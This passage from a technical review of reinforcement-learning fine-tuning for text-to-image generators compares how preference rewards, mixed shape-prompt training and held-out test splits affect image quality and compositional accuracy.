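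Flow-GRPO's GenEval model had a similar small loss of Aesthetic Score. FUDOKI had one too when Wan and colleagues trained it on GenEval, although its five other scores on general prompts rose. These scores barely measure realism, so the small losses don't rule out a larger loss of realism.

Learned rewards can also fail to carry over to other measures of quality. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Back to Move Forward*, trained FLUX.1-dev on two preference models with DanceGRPO:

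| Reward | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | CLIP score | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.388 | 13.68 |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.359 | 0.227 | 0.362 | 14.40 |
| PickScore | 0.323 | 0.239 | 0.376 | 12.63 |

Training on HPS v2.1 lowered PickScore and the match between picture and prompt, and it added unnatural lighting and highlights. Training on PickScore lowered HPSv3 and made pictures darker, with dense texture but blurry outlines.

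Wu and colleagues try to prevent this by correcting some of the rollouts during training. At one random step, their method denoises the picture with strong guidance, adds the noise back with weak guidance, and then continues. The model also learns to reach the corrected picture directly. With HPS v2.1 as the reward, the method kept PickScore at 0.230, but the CLIP score still fell to 0.369. People preferred its image quality to DanceGRPO's in 69% of comparisons, but they didn't compare it with the starting model, so the method may only have reduced the damage.

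### Mixing shapes with other rewards

Developers would rarely train a product only on circles and squares, so Li and colleagues added VVR-Easy prompts to three other training sets. These prompts replaced some of the original ones, so the total stayed the same, and each prompt kept its own reward. One of the three sets combined five rewards: GenEval, GenEval 2, text, PickScore and UnifiedReward.

| Training | VVRBench | GenEval | GenEval 2 | Text accuracy | HPSv3 |
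|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 2 | 3.9% | 0.688 | 0.454 | 0.501 | 8.29 |
| GenEval 2 and shapes | 21.8% | 0.718 | 0.478 | 0.532 | 8.51 |
| Text | 3.6% | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.962 | 7.60 |
| Text and shapes | 24.7% | 0.678 | 0.252 | 0.941 | 7.77 |
| Five rewards | 4.8% | 0.739 | 0.342 | 0.856 | 8.14 |
| Five rewards and shapes | 15.8% | 0.751 | 0.383 | 0.826 | 8.44 |

The mixture with GenEval 2 worked best. It scored higher than GenEval 2 training alone on all ten measures outside VVRBench, even though it included half as many GenEval 2 prompts. However, of the five measures with error margins, only HPS v2.1 and ImageReward clearly rose. People preferred the mixture on 58.6% of the 160 ordinary prompts (interval 52.6% to 64.6%), a modest but probably real improvement. The vase also regained its shading.

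In the other two mixtures, text accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the shapes were mixed with the text prompts and by 3.0 points in the five-reward set, where PickScore also fell slightly. Li and colleagues attribute these losses to the smaller number of original prompts. A longer run could test this by adding the shapes without reducing the number of text prompts.

The mixtures also did worse on shapes. All of them scored below VVR-Easy's 28.3% on VVRBench, and the five-reward mixture, in which only one prompt in six was about shapes, scored lowest.

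### What remains untested

All the VVR training used one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and one algorithm, Flow-GRPO. A stronger generator that already places objects well might gain less from the shapes. There was only one run of each kind, so it is unclear how much the results vary from run to run.

The study doesn't compare its method with SFT either, although that would have been easy to add. The VVR generator draws a correct picture for every task, so the developers already had 100,000 examples to train on. SFT might have taught the model the same counts and positions, but it would also have trained the model to copy the flat drawings, so it might have done more harm to ordinary pictures. Li and colleagues suggest SFT on these drawings before RL, but they didn't try it.

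### Building a test split

Splitting the prompts at random is a poor way to test whether a model has memorised its training scenes. If the training set contains "a bench left of a bear", the test set may well contain "a bear right of a bench", which describes the same scene.

Liu and colleagues handled the simplest case by treating "a photo of A and B" and "a photo of B and A" as the same prompt and removing such pairs from the training set. Li and colleagues compared the scenes behind the prompts as well as the wording. A developer can do this by writing every prompt in one standard form:

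1. List the objects in alphabetical order, each with its count and colour.
2. Rewrite every relation in one direction, so that "a bear right of a bench" becomes left_of(bench, bear).
3. Remove any training prompt whose standard form also appears in a test split.

The remaining test prompts should differ from the training prompts in one known way at a time. Suppose the training set has short prompts for photographs of two to four objects, including giraffes, benches and bears, but never a bench together with a bear:

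| Test split | Example |
|---|---|
| New wording | "Four giraffes, photographed together" |
| New combination | "A photo of a bench left of a bear" |
| New object | "A photo of four zebras" |
| Larger scene | "A photo of six giraffes" |
| New style | "A watercolour of four giraffes" |
| Longer prompt | "Four giraffes at a waterhole at dusk, one of them drinking, with hills behind" |
| Nothing for the rule to check | "A quiet street after rain" |

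New combinations of objects test most directly whether the model has memorised scenes, because it has trained on both objects separately. With 60 training objects there are 1,770 possible pairs, so setting aside a tenth for testing still leaves plenty for training. New wording matters too, as Wang and colleagues showed with reworded prompts.

The developer should run the starting model on every split too, because some splits are harder for any model. The useful figure is

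share of the gain carried over = (gain on the test split) / (gain on the training prompts)

If accuracy rises from 50% to 95% on the training prompts but only from 50% to 60% on new combinations, the gain on new combinations is 22% of the gain in training, and the model has probably learned particular scenes. This percentage can make a model look better than it is on hard splits, so the final accuracy matters as well. On prompts for five or six objects, Flow-GRPO gained 35 points, 78% of its 45-point gain on smaller counts, but still got more than half of the pictures wrong.

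Each split needs enough images. With 100 prompts and one image each, two models with accuracy near 50% need to differ by about 14 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Generating four images per prompt can reduce this to about 7 points, or somewhat more if images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

Accuracy can miss some problems, so people should also recheck a sample of images from each split. The developer can also generate 20 images of one training prompt, such as "four giraffes", from different seeds and compare where the detector draws its boxes. If the giraffes always stand in nearly the same places, and they didn't before training, the model now produces only one arrangement, even if every picture is correct.
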